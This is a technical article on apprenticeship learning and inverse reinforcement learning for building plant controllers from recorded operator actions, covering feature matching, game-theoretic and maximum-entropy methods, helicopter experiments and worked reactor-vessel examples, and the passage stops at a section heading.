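# Apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning for controllers built from recorded expert operations

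## Learning a controller from records of expert operation

Apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are methods for building an automatic controller from records of skilled people at work, such as helicopter pilots, drivers or chemical plant operators. These methods are attractive because, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) puts it, experts can often demonstrate a task that they could not program. The records hold the situation at each moment and the action the person took. The simplest way to use them is to fit a function that copies the person's action in each situation. IRL instead infers a reward, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would explain the behaviour. Engineers can then compute a controller that scores well on that reward. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes a well-known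 case in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 measured features and used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

For example, an operator might run a reactor vessel where gas collects, with a normal pressure of 10 bar and a relief valve that opens at 12 bar. Throughout the shift, the operator makes small changes to the feed, cooling-water and vent valves as the feed and the weather vary. Once a minute, the plant's data store, called a historian, writes a row with the time, pressure, temperature, liquid level, flows and commanded position of each valve. A year of operation produces about half a million rows.

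Plants hold a great deal of data on expert operation. In *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, an article from the automation company ABB, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues report that manual intervention is still common in highly automated plants and that engineers rarely reuse the records of it. Learned control looks most useful in the parts of a plant that still need this intervention. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), ENEOS Materials chose a distillation column that still needed frequent operator action and deliberately left alone the units that conventional controllers ran well.

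Despite its half a million rows, the log omits much of what the operator knew and thought. At 14:07 the vent valve goes from 5% to 20% open, and no column gives the reason. Perhaps the pressure was creeping up, or perhaps a colleague had just phoned to say that a cooling pump was about to go off for maintenance. The log doesn't record moves that the operator considered and rejected, and a near miss appears, at best, as a small, unlabelled bump in the pressure column. Emergencies are rare, and an automatic trip may well act before the operator can, so the log may not contain a single example of a skilled person bringing the vessel back from 11.8 bar. Bratko (1997) thought it of great practical importance to understand what an operator is doing and why, in terms of goals, plans and causal relations, partly so that less gifted operators could learn from exceptional ones. The historian stores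 only readings and commands, so someone has to infer all of that.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the methods use the terms of the Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. The *state* $s_t$ is everything about the process at time $t$ that affects what happens next. The *action* $a_t$ is what the operator or controller does, here the three valve commands. The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that the process moves to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence $(s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \dots$, and the expert records are a set $D$ of trajectories.

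Strictly speaking, a log contains measurements rather than states. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish the two by writing the sensor output as a function of the state and measurement noise. For example, deposits on the inside of the vessel's cooling coil are part of the state because they change how fast the gas cools, but the log has no column for them.

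A *controller*, or policy, $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The human operator counts as one too, usually written $\pi_E$. A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number for how desirable it is to be in a state and take an action there: say, +1 for a minute of good product, a small deduction for gas lost through the vent, a large one if the relief valve opens. The quantity to maximise is the discounted total

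$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The *value* of a controller from state $s$ is the average of this total over everything the dynamics might do, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s, \pi]$. Averaging again over the states in which operation might start gives a single score for the controller, $J(\pi)$.

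The discount factor can affect safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step a minute, an event an hour away keeps about 55% of its weight, and an event eight hours away keeps less than 1%. Preventing a hazard that takes a day to build up therefore adds almost nothing to the discounted total that the controller optimises.

A *constraint* is a limit that must hold regardless of the reward for breaking it. Schoellig and colleagues write it as $g(s,a) \le 0$. For the vessel, $g$ could be the pressure minus 12 bar.

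### Three routes from the log to a controller

*Behaviour cloning* treats the log as a table of questions and answers. It picks the controller with the smallest total error against the recorded actions,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \ell\big(\pi(s), a\big),$$

where $\ell$ might be the squared difference between the valve position that the controller gives and the one the operator chose. There is no reward in this formula and no dynamics, so the log is all it needs. *Imitation Learning from Operator Experiences for a Real time CNC Machine Controller* is a typical application. Its authors collected a month of records from a five-axis machine tool making the same part again and again, and fitted the feed rates that operators chose to sensor data matching what the operators could see. Models that pool many simpler predictors clearly beat the baseline, and the fitted controllers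 also smoothed away noisy behaviour in the operators' actions. That is an improvement if the jerky moves really were noise. If one of them answered something that no sensor picked up, smoothing removes a piece of skill. The sum also runs over rows that come overwhelmingly from calm operation, and once the copy is in charge, small errors can carry the process into states that the log does not cover.

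The second route is *IRL followed by optimisation*. It first finds a reward $\hat R$ under which the operator's behaviour is optimal or nearly so, then computes the controller that maximises it. The log alone is not enough, because the optimiser has to compare the operator's actions with actions the operator never took, and the log does not record what those would have led to. Classical IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, assumes a fully observable state and fully known transition probabilities. Where no such model exists, the optimiser needs a simulator, experiments on the real plant, or a method that works from a fixed dataset. Schoellig and colleagues list model-free reinforcement learning as data-hungry and describe its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic".

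This extra effort gives engineers a reward function that may remain valid when the plant changes. Suppose maintenance replaces the vent valve with a larger one. A cloned controller still opens it to 20%, which now releases far more gas. A reward that scores pressure and lost gas remains correct, and engineers can recompute the controller from it. Arora and Doshi note more generally that even slight changes in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies. The process-control overview *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning* (2024) favours IRL on similar grounds and likens estimating the reward to understanding the expert's intention. This comparison overstates what IRL recovers, since many different rewards fit the same log.

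In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat historical data from a process under control as expert demonstrations and infer rewards and controllers from them. Because such data mix several operating modes, they add a hidden variable that distinguishes the modes, so that each gets its own controller. Their case studies are a stirred-tank reactor and a bioreactor.

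Some authors use *apprenticeship learning* for all learning from an expert. In its narrower sense, it means using IRL to find a controller without claiming to have found the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known measurements, and look for a controller whose long-run totals of those measurements match the expert's. If the totals match, the controller and the expert score nearly the same whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on this match and does not require the true reward. The method needs the log, a sensible list of measurements, and a model or simulator for testing candidate controllers.

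These routes can be combined. *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning* suggests cloning a first controller from the log, then refining it by reinforcement learning on the actual process. Mowbray, Smith and colleagues (2021) also propose a two-step framework, because reinforcement learning alone needs so much data during online training and makes no use of operators' records. If the operator has retired, only the log is available, but all the routes benefit if the expert can still help, for instance by giving the right valve move in a state that the learned controller reached on its own. The machine-tool study ends with the expectation that interactive demonstrations will bring its cloned controllers to maturity.

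### Where the idea of inferring a reward came from

Control theorists posed the question decades before the term IRL was used. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a control law as given and asked for all the performance indices (roughly, rewards with the sign reversed) that would make it optimal. He solved the problem completely for a narrow class of systems with a linear plant and a linear control law, both constant over time, a single control variable, measurable states, and quadratic costs.

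Within a year, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) had tried this on people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, they took published equations for how human operators track a moving signal and worked Kalman's solution backwards to find what those operators were optimising. Several weights came out negative, as if the operator welcomed larger errors, and the results showed little consistency from case to case. They suspected their own assumptions at least as much as the operators. For example, someone who minimises the absolute error can appear irrational when the method allows only squared errors. They also had to rule out trivial answers at the start, since any controller, even an unstable one, is optimal under a suitable loss function.

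Behaviour cloning developed separately. Its founding example is often said to be ALVINN, a road-following neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, though the first version did not learn from a driver. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained it on 1,200 simulated road images, after which it drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training the network on a person's driving. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and learned to reproduce the person's current steering direction. It learned a road from about five minutes of driving and could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau recognised that a person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, and so never demonstrates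 how to get back to it. He created the missing examples by shifting each image sideways and correcting the steering to match. The vessel's log has the same gap at 11.8 bar, but there is no equally simple way to alter a pressure record to create examples of an emergency.

The two lines met around the turn of the century. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the inference of rewards as a general problem for machine learning. According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, one motive was that inferring a demonstrator's reward could be a useful intermediate step in learning the task. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave two algorithms for cases where the whole policy is available and a third for the more realistic case of a finite set of observed trajectories.

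Recovering the reward from expert records is useful because experts may be unable to specify it themselves. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Obermayer and Muckler had already complained in 1965 that designers tried one performance index after another, while the real criterion was their own judgment of the result. Likewise, the vessel's operator cannot say offhand how many kilograms of vented gas a tenth of a bar is worth, though every movement of the vent valve implies some rate of exchange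 between them.

### "As good as the expert" and "as safe as the expert"

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_E) - \varepsilon,$$

with the score $J$ taken under the expert's own unknown reward and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. This is the usual precise meaning of "as good as the expert". A statement about safety has a different shape. It compares the chances of ever breaking the limit during a period of $N$ steps:

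$$\Pr\big[g(s_t,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t \le N \mid \pi\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[g(s_t,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t \le N \mid \pi_E\big].$$

The first inequality does not imply the second, because gains in one part of a total can offset losses in another. Suppose that each hour of good product earns 1 point and each opening of the relief valve loses 50, without discounting. An operator who makes good product 97% of the time and never lets the valve open earns 8,497 points in a year. A controller that makes good product 98% of the time and lets the valve open once earns 8,535. The controller scores higher even though it let the vessel reach 12 bar. A penalty of 5,000 points would reverse the ranking, but a log in which the valve never opened gives little evidence of whether the penalty should be 50 or 5,000.

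Arora and Doshi note that two policies may differ in just one state and still lead to very different outcomes, if the right action in that state is crucial to the task. How often a controller agrees with the operator is therefore not a reliable measure of how well it performs the task.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated highway for two minutes with avoiding collisions as the first priority, and the 1,200 recorded time steps contain no collision. The learned controller's figure for collisions was 0.0001, an excellent match of averages. Read as a share of time, at ten steps a second, that small difference is one step in collision for roughly every 17 minutes of driving. The demonstration does not establish that the human was safer, since a driver with the same collision rate would most likely also have driven for two minutes without a collision. Anyone who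 plans to put such a controller in charge of a pressurised vessel therefore has to find out how much of the operator's safety carries over from the log, and what to add where it does not.

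## Apprenticeship learning by matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng's method starts from a list of measurements, called *features*, that might matter to the expert. For the reactor vessel, one feature could be 1 whenever the pressure is below 10.5 bar and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 whenever the vent valve is more than half open. The vector $\phi(s)$ lists the values of all $k$ features in state $s$, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them:

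$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s), \qquad \|w^*\|_1 = \sum_i |w^*_i| \le 1.$$

Nobody knows the weights $w^*$. The limit on their size keeps the reward for each step between −1 and 1.

The *feature expectations* of a controller are the discounted totals that it collects of each feature, on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

Because the weights are constant, they come outside the sum, and the controller's score is $J(\pi) = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two controllers with the same $k$ totals therefore score the same, however differently they behave. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, multiplying its total by $1-\gamma$ gives the share of time the feature equals 1, with early steps counting for more. The expert's totals $\mu_E$ are averages over $m$ recorded trajectories. These averages use only the states, so the log need not include the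 operator's commands.

### Why matching the totals is enough

Suppose someone finds a controller $\tilde\pi$ whose totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Then for any weights $w$ within the limit,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; 1\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because $\|w\|_2 \le \|w\|_1 \le 1$. The result covers every permitted $w$, including the true one, so there is no need to identify the true $w$. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches feature matching as a way around reward ambiguity for this reason. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) tightens the bound slightly.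 The least favourable reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap, so the loss cannot exceed that gap.

The argument depends on the list of features. Abbeel and Ng show that if no weighted sum of the features can fully express the true reward, the extra loss grows with the largest discrepancy between the reward and the weighted sum in any state. They call this graceful degradation, which is accurate if the discrepancy is small everywhere. But if the engineers left the relief valve off the list, the discrepancy is large when the valve opens, and the bound is of little use.

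### The loop

To find a matching controller, Abbeel and Ng alternate between inferring a reward and optimising for it:

1. Pick any controller $\pi^{(0)}$ and compute its totals $\mu^{(0)}$, by simulation if necessary.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every controller so far by the widest margin: $t = \max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\,\min_j\, w\cdot(\mu_E - \mu^{(j)})$.
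3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best controller for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, measure its totals, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same problem that a support vector machine solves when it looks for the widest gap between two groups of points. The simpler *projection* variant needs no special solver. It keeps a running point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu^{(0)}$. Each round uses the weights $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$ and computes the best controller for them, with totals $\mu$. It then moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line between $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$:

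$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \lambda(\mu-\bar\mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{\|\mu-\bar\mu\|_2^2}.$$

In an invented example with the two vessel features, the operator keeps the pressure below 10.5 bar 90% of the time and has the vent wide open 20% of the time, so $\mu_E = (0.90, 0.20)$.

| Round | Weights (low pressure, open vent) | Best controller for them | Its totals | Running point afterwards |
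|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | never opens the vent | (0.50, 0.00) | (0.50, 0.00) |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.20) | always holds the vent open | (1.00, 1.00) | (0.66, 0.32) |
| 2 | (0.24, −0.12) | opens the vent when pressure rises | (0.94, 0.18) | (0.90, 0.20) |

In round 1 the weights reward venting only because the operator vents more than the starting controller. The resulting controller vents all the time, so the weight on venting turns negative in round 2. The running point then equals the operator's totals, and the loop stops.

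The loop ends with a collection of controllers. For any permitted reward, at least one of them scores within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to proceed. An engineer can examine the controllers and choose an acceptable one, and needs to examine at most $k+1$ of them. Alternatively, a computer can *mix* them by drawing one at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each run and using it until the run ends. In the example, the mixture that matches the operator uses the third controller 85.7% of the time, the first 9.7% and the second 4.6%. Its average totals exactly equal the operator's, but on about one run in ten the vessel is run by a controller that never opens the vent. The engineer's inspection is therefore essential for a pressurised vessel.

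Each round also requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this repetition by adjusting a single controller in steps that narrow the gap between its feature totals and the expert's. The method never computes an explicit reward, and it too works from states alone.

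### How many rounds and how many recordings

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems. By the first, both variants stop after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The distance to the expert's totals is at most $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$ at the start, and as long as it exceeds $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)}$. With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, that factor is about 0.9997, and the worst case comes to roughly 11,000 rounds. In their driving experiment Abbeel and Ng ran 30.

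The second theorem concerns the records. The expert's true totals are unknown, and a few trajectories give only a rough estimate of them. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $m$ independent samples can stray from its true value. It applies the inequality to each feature in turn and adds up the chances of failure. Half of $\varepsilon$ covers the estimation error and the other half is left for the loop.

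With $\gamma = 0.99$ no controller can collect more than 100 in total, so $\varepsilon = 10$ is a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum. For 15 features and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$m \ge \frac{30}{(10\times 0.01)^2}\,\log 600 = 3{,}000 \times 6.40 \approx 19{,}200.$$

At one row a minute, with each trajectory cut off after 229 steps, the required trajectories amount to more than eight years of continuous vessel operation. The cutoff can add another error of up to 10. Reducing the tolerance from 10 to 1 would require a hundred times as many trajectories. Consecutive stretches of one plant log also violate the theorem's assumption that trajectories are independent, with starting states drawn from the same distribution.

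Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many demonstrations the bound would require in small grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves from square to square. They would need 1,624,056 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of no more than a tenth of the difference between the best controller and a random one, and they call such bounds "highly impractical".

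The theorem gives a number of expert trajectories that is always sufficient, but far fewer may be enough in practice. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's learner approached the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, well before methods that copied the expert's actions. The theorem does not cover these smaller numbers, so an engineer who uses them is relying on experience with similar problems.

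### The driving experiment

Abbeel and Ng's car drives on a simulated three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. It can steer into any lane or off the road on either side. Because its speed is fixed, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features record where the car is, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles, each in a single two-minute trajectory of 1,200 steps. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng chose a controller by inspection.

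| Style demonstrated | Share of time in collision, expert | Share of time in collision, learned controller | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
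| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The learned controllers recognisably reproduced every driving style, nasty as well as nice. The nasty controller spent slightly more time in collision than its demonstrator had. The method does not distinguish good experts from bad ones, so if the night shift habitually runs the vessel at 11.5 bar, a controller built from that shift's records will do the same.

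In the nice style, the learned controller was in collision for about one step every 17 minutes. If a crash lasts five steps, or half a second, that is one crash about every 83 minutes. No driver would accept this, yet it hardly affects the score. The controller also spent 9.0% of its time in the left lane, compared with 13.3% for the demonstrator. This difference is harmless, but under the experiment's weights it changes the score about forty times as much as the collisions do.

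A tolerance of 10 allows far worse behavior. If one of the vessel's features marks an open relief valve and all the other features match the operator's exactly, the controller can have the valve open a tenth of the time and still be within tolerance. Penalizing an open valve more heavily does not help, because the weights must still add up to no more than 1. If one step with the valve open is 10,000 times as bad as one step of lost product, the rescaled weight on product almost vanishes, and the tolerance still allows ten steps with the valve open. Excluding rare disasters would require a tiny $\varepsilon$, and the number of trajectories needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. A hard limit on the pressure would express the requirement directly, but feature matching cannot include one.

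Brown and Niekum show that ranking drivers by how far their feature totals are from the expert's can put them in the wrong order. They recorded 100 steps of collision-free driving in which the car changed lanes at random, and compared three controllers with that recording. The careful one never hit a car but preferred the right lane. The careless one changed lanes at random, ignoring other cars, and averaged 13.65 collisions. The aggressive one tried to hit cars and averaged 42.75. Measured by the largest gap in any feature, the careful driver ranked worst at 5.51, behind the aggressive driver at 4.11 and the careless driver at 1.93. Collisions are brief but the car is always in a lane, so the careful driver's lane preference produced a larger gap than the other drivers' collisions. Brown and Niekum obtained the right order by considering only rewards that made the recorded actions likely,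 which requires a probability model of the expert.

Feature totals are averages, so an operator who loses a little gas every day and one who loses a great deal once a year can have the same totals. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that standard imitation methods reproduce the expert's average performance without accounting for the expert's attitude to risk. They propose matching the whole distribution of outcomes, mostly for cases where the reward is known. This helps less with rare events, because if the two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs are guaranteed only to be within $\varepsilon/\alpha$, which is $100\varepsilon$ for the worst 1% of runs. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of matching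 averages, and infer a distribution of rewards for each state and action instead of a single number.

### Doing better than the expert

Matching also ties the learner to the expert's faults. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, noted that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee works in both directions: the learner does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". Their remedy is to use something engineers often do know, which is whether more of a feature is good or bad. They define every feature so that more is better, which makes all the weights zero or positive, and let the weights add up to 1. They then treat learning as a game. One player chooses a mixture of controllers $\psi$, an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert, and the value of the game is

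$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\;\min_{w \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1}\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big).$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same whichever player moves first, and if the opponent fixes the weights first, the learner can respond with the best controller for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert. If some mixture collects more of every feature than the expert does, $v^*$ is positive, and the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

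The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it computes the best controller for the current weights and compares that controller's feature totals with the expert's. It then lowers the weights of features on which the controller is ahead, relative to those on which it is behind. The final mixture picks one of these controllers uniformly at random. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k \ln k$.

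Syed and Schapire tested this on a small driving game with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The "fast" expert drives at top speed and ignores collisions, and the "bad" expert drives slowly, hits cars and leaves the road.

| Controller | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, from the fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
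| Game method, from the fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, from the bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, from the bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, without an expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The game method improved on both experts, but learning from an expert who is excellent at one thing and reckless about another can produce a more dangerous controller than learning without an expert. The controller that learned from the fast expert hit a car every two seconds, while the one that had no expert hit none. The game requires the learner never to do worse than the expert, and the true reward might depend on speed alone, so a learner with the fast expert cannot slow down, even to avoid a crash.

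The method also depends on giving each feature the right sign. For the vessel, low pressure is good and lost gas is bad, but whether more cooling water is good in itself is unclear. Syed and Schapire advise including an uncertain feature twice, once with each sign. If every feature appears in both forms, $v^*$ is zero and the method goes back to imitating the expert.

They also sketch a method that does not require a known model of the dynamics. It builds a model from the expert's trajectories and makes any state-action pair that the expert rarely visited lead to a "dead state". This discourages the controller from straying into situations the expert rarely encountered or taking actions the expert rarely took. The number of trajectories needed grows with the cube of the number of states, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest for a plant.

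### Stanford's helicopters

The best-known application of apprenticeship learning is a series of experiments at Stanford University with radio-controlled helicopters about 1.4 metres long. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports the first of them. The team ran the 2004 algorithm on a recorded flight and found that the weights it produced along the way were often "unsafe to fly on the helicopter". The vessel example suggests a reason, since each early controller there was optimal only for a poor guess at the reward, and one of them never opened the vent. The team therefore adjusted the weights by hand, raising or lowering those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. Arora and Doshi's survey describes this 24-feature case less cautiously than the original paper, as one in which researchers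 inferred the pilot's preferences.

With these weights, the helicopter performed flips, rolls and two kinds of "funnel", in which it flies sideways around a circle while pitched at a steep angle. In one funnel, its root-mean-square distance from the intended path was within 1.5 metres over twelve circuits. According to the team, expert pilots can keep this up for one or two.

Later the team stopped inferring weights and inferred the flight path that the pilot had intended. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, asked their pilot for about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and kept the best five or so. None was perfect, but the faults differed from one flight to the next. Averaging the flights moment by moment would not have worked, since the pilot flew each at a different pace and the average might be a path that no helicopter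 could fly. They modelled the intended path $z_t$ as hidden, and each recorded point $y_j^k$ of demonstration $k$ as a distorted observation of it:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + b_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + d^k_j + \text{noise}.$$

Here $f$ is a rough model of the helicopter, fitted to 20 minutes of flight data, and $b_t$ corrects it at each point of the manoeuvre. The index $\tau^k_j$ matches moment $j$ of the demonstration to a moment on the intended path, and $d^k_j$ is the pilot's slow drift out of position. The algorithm alternates between estimating the path for a given time alignment and realigning the demonstrations with the estimated path. The team could also add what the pilot knew about a good performance, for example that a flip should stay in one place or a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

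The aligned flights also gave the team a more accurate model of the helicopter for each part of the manoeuvre. This mattered because the rough model's predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes off by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. The reward simply penalised departures from the inferred path. During flight, the computer planned two seconds ahead and revised its plan 20 times a second. After each flight, the team could use the new data to improve the model and fly again.

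The helicopter flew loops, rolls, flips and "tic-tocs", in which it swings like an upside-down pendulum. It also flew two airshows that combined many manoeuvres. In the first airshow, it averaged 3.29 metres from the target path on its first attempt and 1.75 metres after learning from its own flights. The pilot agreed that it flew better than the demonstrations. The team had repeatedly tried and failed to write a tic-toc path by hand, but the helicopter flew the inferred path on the first attempt. It also performed "chaos", in which it flips while spinning rapidly, although the pilot had demonstrated only flips.

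The most interesting result for safety is *autorotation*, the emergency procedure for landing after an engine failure. The pilot lets the air rushing past keep the rotor turning during the descent, then uses the rotor's energy to slow down just above the ground. The team took the pilot's best demonstration of the slowing-down phase and stretched it so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed. They then switched off the engine in flight 25 times, and the helicopter landed gently and undamaged each time. This shows that a controller can learn emergency skills from an expert, provided the expert can demonstrate them. A pilot can practise engine failure on purpose with a five-kilogram model, but nobody would bring a reactor vessel to 11.8 bar to record how the operator recovers.

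The comparison with the pilot mainly measures accuracy, and 25 good landings cannot rule out a failure rate of a few per cent. Abbeel and colleagues offer no formal proof that the controller would cope with changes in the helicopter's mass, engine or servos. They judged it nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres, based on many successful flights and extensive simulation. They also used a safety pilot, who had to hold down a switch for the transmitter to pass on the computer's commands.

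## Inferring a reward with probability models and adversarial training

Many controllers, and many mixtures of controllers, can match an expert's feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no rule for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) supplies one. It treats the expert's behaviour as partly random and assigns a probability to every possible trajectory. Among the distributions whose average features equal the expert's, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows.

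If each action has a single, certain outcome, that distribution has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta')}.$$

Here $f(\zeta)$ lists the feature totals along trajectory $\zeta$, and $\theta$ holds the reward weights, so $\theta\cdot f(\zeta)$ is the trajectory's reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model gives some probability even to poor trajectories, so an occasional operator mistake does not contradict it.

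### One step of the fit

The best weights are those that make the log most probable. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is $\theta\cdot f(\zeta) - \log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own average of the features. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta\mid\theta)\, f(\zeta),$$

the expert's average feature totals $\tilde f$ minus the model's. If the operator collects less of a feature than the model predicts, the weight on that feature goes down. At the maximum the two averages agree, so the fitted model inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. With certain outcomes, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

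In an invented example, the vessel's operator has three ways to respond to a pressure rise:

| Response | Minutes above 10.5 bar | Gas lost (kg) | Share of the log | Model before the step | Model after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vent stays shut | 3 | 0 | 10% | 33% | 25% |
| Vent partly open | 1 | 1 | 70% | 33% | 35% |
| Vent wide open | 0 | 3 | 20% | 33% | 40% |

The operator averages 1.0 minutes of high pressure and 1.3 kg of lost gas. With both weights at zero, the model's averages are 1.33 minutes and 1.33 kg, so the gradient is (−0.33, −0.03). Adding half the gradient to the weights gives −0.167 and −0.017. The rewards of the three responses are then −0.50, −0.18 and −0.05. Their exponentials are 0.61, 0.83 and 0.95, and dividing each by the sum gives the last column. The model now gives too high a probability to opening the vent wide, and its average gas loss is 1.54 kg,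 so the next step mainly lowers the weight on gas. Further steps lead to weights of about −1.71 per minute and −1.48 per kilogram, which reproduce the shares in the log. These weights imply that avoiding a minute of high pressure is worth about 1.16 kg of gas to this operator.

This fit does not converge on a weight for events that never occur in the log. Suppose a fourth response lets the relief valve open, and a third feature counts the openings. The operator's count is zero and the model's is always slightly above zero, so the gradient on this weight stays negative and the fit keeps lowering the weight until a penalty on large weights or a limit on the number of steps stops it. The log shows that the operator avoids opening the relief valve, but the engineer's settings determine how strongly the reward discourages it.

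Realistic problems have too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of every path that can follow each action. An action's probability is its share of the total for its state. They then carry these probabilities forward from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each state under the model. Both passes require knowing the dynamics.

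### When outcomes are random

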